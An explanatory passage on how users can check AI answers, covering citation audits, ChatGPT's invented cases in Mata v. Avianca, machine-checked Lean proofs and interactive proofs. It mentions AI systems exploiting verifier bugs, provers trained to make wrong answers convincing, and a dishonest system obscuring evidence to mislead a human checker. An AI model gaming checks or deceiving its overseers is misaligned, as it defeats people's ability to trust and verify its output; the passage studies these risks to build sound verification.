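A system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. The user can still compare the answer with the cited page, but can't tell from it where the answer came from. A search for pages that agree with a sentence will also often find one even when the sentence is wrong. If the pharmacist's system had wrongly answered 2,000 mg, a search for "metformin maximum 2,000 mg" would find many respectable pages, since that is the limit for patients with healthier kidneys.

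With exact quotation, the system copies a passage from the source and shows it beside the claim. Software can confirm that the words appear on the page by matching the text, and the user has to read only a sentence or two. The remaining risk is that the quotation lacks context. For example, "Maximum daily dose 2,000 mg" would be an exact quotation from the regulator's table, but from the wrong row for a patient with a GFR of 38.

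Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured how much goes wrong when a system rewrites its sources. They tested three research agents, programs that search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. Two of the agents copied passages word for word, and only 4% and 6% of the sampled passages had lost context they needed. When Nvidia's AI-Q, one of these two, summarised all the pages from a search together, 62% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. The comparison is a little unfair to the summaries, because a lost citation counted as a mistake there and a copied passage can't lose its citation. Error rates were much lower, at 1% and 15%, when the other two agents summarised one page at a time.

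### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures of how well citations support an answer:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that help to support their claim ÷ all citations

*Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports, defines "help to support" precisely. A citation helps to support a claim if the claim's sources together support it and the citation either supports the claim alone or is needed for the other sources to support it.

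Suppose the pharmacist gets an answer with four claims. The claim that the limit is 1,000 mg cites the regulator's table and a blog about diet. The claim that the kidneys remove metformin from the body cites a textbook that says so. The other two claims, about lactic acidosis and about how often to test the patient's kidneys, cite nothing. The sources support two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. If the system dropped the blog, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%.

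Neither measure counts true claims. The uncited claim about lactic acidosis is true but lowers recall, while a false claim copied accurately from a cited page would raise it.

### Sources that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. The systems probably invented most of these, although a real page that the archive never saved would look the same. Other dead links had once worked.

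The ten systems are now old, and dead links are the easiest failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. It had been 16% for GPT-5.1. Users who click the links are also more likely to notice a missing page than any other fault.

### Sources that do not support the claim

A working link to a page on the right topic looks convincing even when the page doesn't contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used another model to compare each cited claim with its source. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

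Three audits looked at AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected overviews for trending searches. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by the company Oumi that used short factual questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions.

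| Audit | What it checked | Claims that the sources supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews, March and April 2026 | 89% |
| Webb | 4,876 claims in AI Overviews, early 2026 | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews, September 2026 | about 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims in research reports by 11 leading models | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |

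The three figures for Google's product differ partly because the audits used different questions. Health questions several sentences long are harder to answer from a web page than questions about who won an Oscar. The audits also differ in what they accepted as support. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview backed it, and a typical overview cited eight pages. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to. A reader checking a claim is closer to Oumi's position, unless they are willing to read every cited page.

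An unsupported claim can still be true. In Oumi's test, 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had sources for everything they said. A user who rejected every overview with an unsupported claim would discard 57% of the correct ones. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi sells tools for building the kind of software it used as a judge, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

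A cited page that contradicts a claim is a worse problem than one that doesn't mention it. Xu and colleagues found that for about 4% of claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with each other about it, and that they didn't mention another 7%. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

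For research agents, more searching seems to make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its search tools twice, the sources supported 79% of its claims, but with up to 150 uses they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. These figures are probably too low, because a link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, whether or not it was meant to cover them.

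Hirsch and colleagues traced where such errors begin. In AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 85% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, where the material contained the claim but the agent had lost the reference, given an incomplete one or relied on notes that had none. The sample was only 20 reports per system, but the results suggest that many claims that seem unsupported in research reports do have a source. However, users can't tell a lost reference from an invented claim without searching again.

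### Sources that are wrong, and answers that leave things out

These audits check answers against the cited page, so they can't detect errors in the page itself. Researchers usually judge pages by who published them, and two of the audits disagree. Xu and colleagues found that the sites in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the ordinary results beside them. Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited health pages scored slightly worse than Google's top five ordinary results on four of six criteria, such as whether a qualified author or reviewer stands behind the page. The overviews cited more commercial publishers like WebMD and fewer hospitals and government agencies. The second finding is more relevant to medical questions, because half of the searches in Xu and colleagues' audit were about sport and its credibility ratings were made for news sites. In Oumi's test, Facebook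 and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

Agnoli and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers directly. Their 3,611 questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against those lists. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

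Overviews whose sources supported more of their statements were no more accurate than the others, and overviews with no sources scored about as well as those with them. High-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, were the most likely to get an answer without sources (18%, compared with 6% for low-risk questions).

Checking a source can still be useful. The software that judged support disagreed with human coders about one statement in five, and errors of this size can hide a modest relationship. Also, 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content rather than stated errors. A citation can help a user check what an answer says, but not notice what it leaves out. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and none of the cited pages gave that instruction. A parent who opened the links could have discovered this, but would have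 had more trouble noticing that an answer had omitted a warning sign.

The 57% in the table also makes the overviews look better supported than they are, because it covers only statements that had a citation. Another 4,996 factual statements had none. If they count as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, the figure falls to about 40%.

### The lawyers who asked ChatGPT

A source may also fail because it isn't independent of the system it is supposed to support. The best-known example comes from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca, in which he said a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it in March 2023.

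Castel (2023), the judge in the case, found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that ChatGPT had fabricated decisions that the response cited. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the decisions. Schwartz had looked for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it either. He assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get, and testified, "I just never thought it could be made up."

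When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts. According to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, they had already received ChatGPT answers stating that the cases "indeed exist" and were in the databases LexisNexis and Westlaw. The excerpt of *Varghese* begins with a woman suing over a man's death, then describes a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking. It cites other cases that don't exist, and the volume and page number given for *Varghese* belong to an unrelated case. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the decisions after others had questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

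Schwartz's apparent evidence for *Varghese* was the citation, the assurance and the text, all of which came from ChatGPT. An assurance is evidence only to the extent that the source would have been less likely to give it if the claim were false. Suppose half of a chatbot's citations are real, and when a user asks about them, it calls 98% of the real ones and 95% of the invented ones real. A citation that it calls real then has a 51% chance of being real (0.98 ÷ 1.93), up from 50%. Suppose instead that the user looks in a legal database that contains 99% of real cases and returns a false match for one invented case in a thousand. A citation that the user finds there is about 99.9% likely to be real, and one that is missing is about 99% likely to be invented.

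A person who wrongly trusts a chatbot can also mislead people who trust that person. LoDuca read none of the cases because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research. He was relying on Schwartz's general reliability, which is ordinarily a good reason, but Schwartz had built his record over years of looking cases up, and this time he had relied on a chatbot.

Lawyers still file invented citations. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court decisions that dealt with material made up by AI. His list can include only cases that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

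### Generated text that arrives through a tool

An AI system can end up in Schwartz's position without any human involved. Many systems use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and treat whatever the tools return as information. Some of these tools are language models. Suppose the pharmacist's system sends its answer to a "renal dosing expert", gets the reply "1,000 mg is correct", and shows her a message that a specialist tool has confirmed the dose. If the expert is just another chatbot under a different name, nobody has checked the dose against a table.

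Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this "semantic laundering". A weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and comes out looking like an observation, although nothing has happened on the way to support it. They divide tools into three classes:

- observers, such as sensors and database queries, which report on the world
- computations, such as sorting or filtering, which derive results from observations by fixed rules
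- generators, such as language models, which produce new claims

They argue that a system that accepts generators' outputs as observations will inevitably justify its claims in a circle, even with a better model. They propose labeling each tool by its class and never counting a generator's output as an observation.

How a claim reaches a user doesn't make it true, and on-screen labels such as "confirmed by tool" would be useful to that user. The claim that better models can't help is overstated. If a second model has a strong record on kidney dosing and tends to make different mistakes from the first, its agreement is some reason to believe the dose, as a second pharmacist's opinion would be. A reliabilist would certainly say so. But the agreement is still not an observation, and two models that learned from the same web pages may share the same mistakes.

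The labels also need to reflect where the content came from, not just which tool retrieved it. A database query counts as an observer, but the record it returns may be a summary that a chatbot wrote. A web search shows only that a page contains certain words. If another chatbot wrote the page, the user has a link to a real source that is no more reliable than the answer.

Even a genuine observation can stop supporting an answer. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an AI agent that checks a woman's passport application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The record of the check remains, but it applies to the earlier draft. Citations can go out of date in the same way when a regulator revises a dose table after the system has read it, so a link should come with the date the system retrieved the page.

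### What checking costs

A user who has the time can discover most of these faults by opening the sources. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 41 web addresses per report from OpenAI's research agent and 113 from Google's. If each source takes three minutes to open, read and compare, checking an average report would take about two hours for OpenAI's agent and more than five and a half hours for Google's. The participants who saw Theta's wrong answers spent only about half a minute longer when there were three links.

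Spot checks save time but easily miss occasional faults. If each citation has a one in ten chance of being bad, a user who checks five at random finds at least one fault with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

A report with 30 such citations will contain three bad ones on average, but a user who spends 15 minutes checking will find nothing wrong 59% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding a bad one, the user would have to check 22 citations, which takes over an hour. Even after finding one, the user wouldn't know which others are bad.

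A spot check is much better at identifying a thoroughly bad report. If 43% of citations fail, as Agnoli and colleagues estimated for cited health statements, a user who checks five citations will find at least one failure 94% of the time. If the user finds two or three failures, they can stop reading.

Choosing which citations to check usually makes more sense than picking them at random. The pharmacist needs to check only the source for the 1,000 mg, which takes three minutes, and can ignore the history of the drug. Exact quotations make checking even faster. If a link opens the page at the quoted sentence and comparing takes 20 seconds, all 30 citations take ten minutes. But a user who checks only the quoted sentence may miss the heading that specifies which patients it applies to.

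Software can do some of the checking. Users lose little by letting a program test whether a link works, because that requires no judgement. Deciding whether a page supports a claim does require judgement, and a user who leaves that to a program is depending on its general reliability. At some point it may also be quicker to ignore the answer and go straight to a source the user already trusts. The pharmacist, for example, could probably find the dose table in three minutes without an AI system.

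### The American rule on reviewing the basis

American law gives software makers a reason to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, but in December 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the exclusion. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), which reproduces the text, the agency issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version published three weeks earlier.

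Software has to meet four criteria to escape regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors. The other three, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out, are that its purpose is

- to display, analyse or print medical information
- to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
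- to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software in deciding about a patient.

In effect, the last criterion lets a case-specific ground replace some official scrutiny of general reliability. A program that shows the pharmacist her patient's GFR, the recommended 1,000 mg and the row of the regulator's table would probably meet it. If the program gave only the dose, it would not meet the criterion, however accurate it was, and its maker would have to satisfy the FDA's rules for devices.

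To review the basis for a recommendation, a clinician needs enough time as well as the right information on the screen. According to an article in the National Law Review, the new guidance takes account of how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A page of references that a pharmacist could read before filling a prescription is no use to a doctor who has two minutes to respond to an alarm. Another article in the National Law Review adds that the software should give the clinician relevant patient information and point out what is unknown. This would help clinicians notice omissions, which citations alone don't reveal.

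The criterion is about what the software is meant to make possible. Congress's wording sets no minimum for citation recall and doesn't require clinicians to open the sources. A maker could therefore design a program for independent review and sell it to a hospital where clinicians don't have time for that review.

The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals. If the patient with a GFR of 38 used a similar program at home, its maker couldn't avoid regulation by showing the same table. The patient could read the table as easily as the pharmacist, but might not know which row applied to them.

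## Answers that come with proofs or checks

A dose table helps the pharmacist only because she trusts the regulator that published it. Some answers can come with material that lets a user confirm them without trusting the source at all. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is the largest whole number that divides both. It answers 21 and adds three equations:

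1071 = 21 × 51

462 = 21 × 22

21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071

The first two equations show that 21 divides both numbers, and the third shows that no larger number does. Any number that divides 462 and 1071 also divides 7 × 462 and 3 × 1071, so it divides the difference between those products, which is 21, and can't be larger than 21.

Computer scientists call extra data of this kind a certificate. The check works however unreliable the chatbot is, because a wrong answer has no certificate. If the chatbot had answered 42, the first equation would fail, since 1071 is odd. If it had answered 7, it could have supplied the first two equations (1071 = 7 × 153 and 462 = 7 × 66) but not the third, because adding and subtracting multiples of 462 and 1071 gives only multiples of 21. The user has to follow the argument once and check the equations with a calculator, but doesn't need to know how often the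 chatbot is right or how it found the numbers.

A certifying algorithm is a program that delivers a certificate with every answer. Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors becomes one if the program keeps track of its steps. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, a path is a certificate that it does. Certificates can also support negative answers. To show that the maze has no way out, a program can shade an area that contains the entrance but not the exit and has a wall along its whole edge.

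A certificate may be hard to find even when it is easy to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if an AI system produced a list of 300 names, a computer could quickly check that all 44,850 pairs are friends. A claim that no such group exists is much harder to support, because nobody knows of a kind of certificate for it that would always be available and quick to check.

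### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but a long one can take experts months to check. Mathematicians increasingly use software to check proofs. In Lean, the most widely used such system, people or AI models write the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A fairly small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, a few axioms and the earlier steps.

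In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns a calculation on a square grid of numbers called the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, a much more familiar quantity, is ad − bc. For larger grids the two still differ only in their minus signs, but the determinant is quick to compute and the permanent seemed not to be. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, according to Anthropic's theorem, computing the permanent of an n × n grid by addition and multiplication takes at least

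2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is some positive constant. That eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean code, and that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless thinks that the Lean versions certify the two results well beyond what a journal would normally demand. That seems right, because Lean's kernel checks every step, including routine-looking ones that a referee might skip.

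The kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a formula may not mean what it would on paper. The same problem can arise with software. A company could validly prove that its dosing program never recommends more than 2,000 mg of metformin a day, but the proof wouldn't protect a patient with a GFR of 38, whose limit is 1,000 mg.

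Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI didn't state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes this kind of mistake as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. When there is a mismatch, the kernel's approval supports a different claim from the paper's, though the paper's theorem may still be true, since the file may prove something weaker.

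### Checking what a theorem says

Anthropic's release of an AI-written solution to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December 2026 illustrates what confirming a statement involves. The problem is about rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. In ordinary space, a rotation around a vertical pole keeps the line along the pole in place. It also keeps the horizontal plane through the pole's base in place, although points within the plane move. The question was whether every such rule on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, keeps some smaller closed piece of this kind in place. Anthropic's internal model constructed a rule that keeps no such piece in place.

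*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) covers both the proof and the statement. The auditors rebuilt the 3,753 lines of Lean from scratch and ran them through three separately written proof checkers, which all accepted them. They also confirmed that the proof used only three standard axioms and contained no "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step.

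Then the auditors traced every term in the formal statement back to its definition. If the statement had been about Banach spaces, a broader family than Hilbert spaces, the theorem would not have been new, because mathematicians had already found rules of this kind on some Banach spaces in the 1980s. If it had left out the word "closed", it would have been false, as the auditors proved separately. When they deleted that condition, Lean rejected the proof. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading a proof, but reading this one requires knowing what a Hilbert space is. Users who don't know that have to trust the people who read the statement, so the machine-checked proof is not user-accessible to them.

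The kernel may have faults. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a weakness. A check that is good enough for honest mistakes may therefore be too weak against a system that searches for ways to pass it. Running several checkers gives some protection, but they would all share any flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Aaronson also notes that by late November several AI results had been retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate.

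A mathematician who has read the statement and run the checkers is justified in believing the theorem, and that belief is about as safe as any in mathematics. But they may still have no idea why the theorem is true. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes trying to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. The proof also has a Lean certificate, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Understanding can come later, as it did for the invariant subspace construction, when the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable account within days.

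Hila, who requires a grasp of why a claim is true, would say that people given an unreadable proof lack the better sort of knowledge. They do lack this understanding, which mathematicians value highly because understanding a proof helps them see how to solve other problems, but they don't need it to rely on the theorem.

### Interactive proofs

Sometimes a user can't get a certificate but can still be convinced by asking questions. Suppose an AI system claims that two network diagrams, each with a hundred points joined by lines, are really different, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Nobody knows of a certificate for such claims that is always available and quick to check. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, describe a test that works anyway:

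1. The user secretly picks one of the two diagrams by tossing a coin.
2. The user shuffles its labels and sends the result to the AI system.
3. The system has to say which diagram it came from.

If the diagrams are different, a powerful enough system can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram contains no information about the coin, and the system can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

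Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A prover, which may be very powerful and dishonest, tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the two standard requirements:

- completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts an honest prover's case with probability at least 1 − ε₁
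- soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε₂, whatever the prover does.

In the diagram test with 20 rounds, ε₁ is zero and ε₂ is about one in a million. A certificate is the simplest case, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier asks no questions.

Soundness holds whatever the prover does, as long as the verifier keeps its random choices secret from the prover. It covers every wrong answer, including those from a system that has studied the verifier's method. A test score is more limited. If a supplier reports that users caught 95% of wrong answers, that figure describes only the wrong answers in the test, and a different system might produce ones that are harder to catch.

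A sound check helps the user only if the AI system can produce a proof that passes it. Shu and colleagues gave ten models 100 true claims to prove to a program whose chance of accepting a false claim was at most one in eight million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved 62 on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra proved 41. Sol proved 25 of the 36 claims that needed only a certificate and 21 of the 40 that needed several rounds of questions. Each model also found the right method for seven or eight of those 40 claims but still failed to prove them. Newer models would probably do better, and the researchers had excluded claims that every weaker model could prove. When a system fails in this way, its user has a true claim without a proof, which is frustrating but not dangerous.

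### Training models to prove their answers

Noga Amit and colleagues proposed Self-Proving Models in 2024. They specify a verifier by hand, such as a program that tests the three equations for a greatest common divisor, and train a model to prove its answers to that verifier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that the soundness guarantee has to hold against every prover, whereas the guarantee that the model can convince the verifier is an average over the questions people ask.

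Suppose a model gives a valid proof of its answer for 95% of questions about common divisors. The user can be certain those answers are right because the proof check makes no errors. For the other 5%, the proof fails and the user knows not to rely on the answer. An ordinary model that is right 95% of the time has the same average reliability, but its users can't tell which answers are wrong.

Hand-written verifiers exist for few of the questions people ask, so other researchers train the verifier too. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which one neural network learns to argue for answers and another learns to judge the arguments. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained provers on school mathematics, some to argue for right answers and others to make wrong ones look convincing. Over several rounds, the helpful provers became more accurate,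 the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time found the helpful provers' solutions easier to check. This is encouraging given the evidence that training on people's preferences makes raters accept more answers, both right and wrong.

A trained verifier is not guaranteed to be sound. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a verifier that judges whether code meets its specification. If developers train it to make few errors on average, it will usually judge new code correctly, but a prover may still be able to submit particular bad code that fools it every time. Ideally, developers would minimise the worst-case error instead, so that no code has much chance of fooling the verifier. But they can only measure the worst case on the examples they have, and a clever prover will look for others. Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that in the single-message version of Anil's game,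 a pair of networks can play optimally without forming a valid proof system.

### When a person does the checking

In the standard theory the verifier is an algorithm that never makes a slip. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who gets tired and makes mistakes. Their main example is an organiser whose AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The review goes as follows:

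1. Before any discussion, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for instance that Lee's two sessions don't overlap.
2. The organiser draws a requirement at random and asks the AI system for the relevant records.
3. The organiser compares the reply with the original records.
4. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the claim. If it passes, a running evidence value goes up.
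5. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

The organiser can also ask for explanations, but these don't add to the evidence value, so a system can't gain acceptance through fluent explanations.

The guarantees depend on three numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The third, a, is the lowest chance that the system supplies an adequate reply when the claim is true. The evidence value starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by

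1 ÷ (1 − c(1 − q)).

The divisor is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check. It assumes the worst about human mistakes, namely that every botched check passes. If the organiser accepts the claim only when the evidence value reaches 1/δ, two bounds follow. With n checks needed to reach the threshold, and the same a and c throughout, they are

P(accepting a false claim) ≤ δ

P(accepting a true claim) ≥ (a × c)ⁿ.

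Suppose a check misses a false claim half the time, and the organiser wants to accept false claims at most 5% of the time, so the evidence value must reach 20. A person who never slips doubles the evidence value with each pass (2, 4, 8, 16, 32) and needs five checks. A person who slips once in ten checks multiplies it by only 1.82 each time and needs six. Even if the AI system always replies adequately, this person is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of accepting a true claim. With one slip in a hundred, five checks are enough and the guarantee is 95%. Adding checks reduces the chance of accepting a false claim, but it also gives the person more opportunities to reject a true one by mistake.

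The first bound holds even against a system that adapts its replies to mislead the organiser, so the value of c has to hold against such a system too. A dishonest system could supply accurate records in a form that leads people to make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on a similar arrangement, where one AI or human adviser argued for an answer and a judge asked questions. Many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A person's average success rate on clear records therefore wouldn't be enough to establish c, and nobody has yet measured c for the reviews that Zhang and colleagues propose.

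### Twenty requirements and a matrix

Whether random checks save any work depends on how an error shows up. Take a schedule with 20 requirements, one of which fails. A randomly drawn requirement misses the conflict 19 times in 20. If the organiser makes each draw independently, so that some requirements come up twice, the chance of missing the conflict n times is 0.95ⁿ. It falls below 5% only at n = 59:

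0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051, and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

Checking each requirement once takes 20 checks and is certain to find the conflict. Drawing requirements at random is worse, even with a perfect checker. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who makes a mistake in one of every ten checks, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser would need 332 passed checks.

A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 does much better on a different task. Suppose an AI system multiplies two square grids of numbers (matrices) A and B and claims that the product is C. Multiplying them again would settle the matter but takes a lot of arithmetic. Freivalds' test instead multiplies each grid by a single column of numbers:

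1. Fill a column t with zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry.
2. Compute B × t, and then multiply the result by A.
3. Compute C × t.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system gives 51 instead of 50. If both coin tosses come up 1, the first route gives 41 and 93 and the second gives 41 and 94, so the test catches the error. If the second toss comes up 0, the wrong entry is multiplied by zero, so both routes give the same result and the test misses the error.

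The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If the toss that multiplies a wrong entry changes from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed, the gap between the two results changes by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. Five rounds with fresh tosses therefore let a wrong product through at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%.

The two tasks differ because each round of Freivalds' test depends on the whole grid, so it has a good chance of detecting a single wrong number anywhere. A check on one requirement can only find a fault in that requirement. If one of the 400 entries in a 20 × 20 product was wrong, someone recomputing entries at random, with repeats allowed, would need 1,197 draws to get the same 5% chance of missing it. Freivalds' test saves the most arithmetic on large grids. For two 1,000 × 1,000 grids, direct multiplication takes about two billion additions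 and multiplications, while five rounds of the test take about 30 million.

For people, easier arithmetic may matter more than the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of the test with one direct multiplication of 20 × 20 grids, with the same total effort and tools for each. On their assumptions, the reviewer does the direct multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%, and this bound misses the 5% target. The five smaller checks lower the bound to 3.3% and still accept a right product at least 91.1% of the time. However, they chose the figures for mental effort themselves, and when they halve the assumed difficulty of the direct multiplication, it also meets the target.

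Splitting up a task doesn't always help people. In a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues mention, William Saunders and others showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second AI model plays the human. The first model answers a multiple-choice question and lists claims in support. The second can accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, of which the researchers used 513 questions.

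| Questions | Answering model and checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

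On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was correct for the first two pairs. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, probably because it lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad argument. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

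These results don't test the two bounds. The checking model followed no prescribed checks and used no evidence threshold, so it was judging whether an argument seemed good, which the protocol is meant to avoid. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the source of most of the figures, states that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to such dialogues. In its headline result for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, 84.2% of the answers accepted without a change were right, compared with 93.5% in the later paper, although Haiku accepted a larger share of answers. The outcome may therefore depend a good deal on how researchers set up the dialogue. Because no people took part, the simulations also don't measure how often a tired organiser misreads a timetable.

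### Proofs about the system that gave the answer

A supplier can also attach a cryptographic proof of computation to each answer. It first publishes a short fingerprint of its model, which would change if anyone altered the model. The proof then shows that the fingerprinted model produced this output from the user's question. The user's device can check the proof without seeing or running the model, but producing the proof usually takes far more computing than producing the answer.

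A cryptographic proof that a system computed an answer would be equally valid if the answer were wrong. If the pharmacist's system answers 2,000 mg for her patient, the proof shows only that the system computed 2,000 mg. A user who reads "cryptographically verified" beside an answer could easily think it means the answer is correct.

The proof is still useful because it connects the answer to the system that somebody tested, which the voting study mostly couldn't do. It would show the pharmacist that the supplier hasn't swapped the tested model for a cheaper one. That makes the 95% figure more relevant to her answer, though it is still an average.

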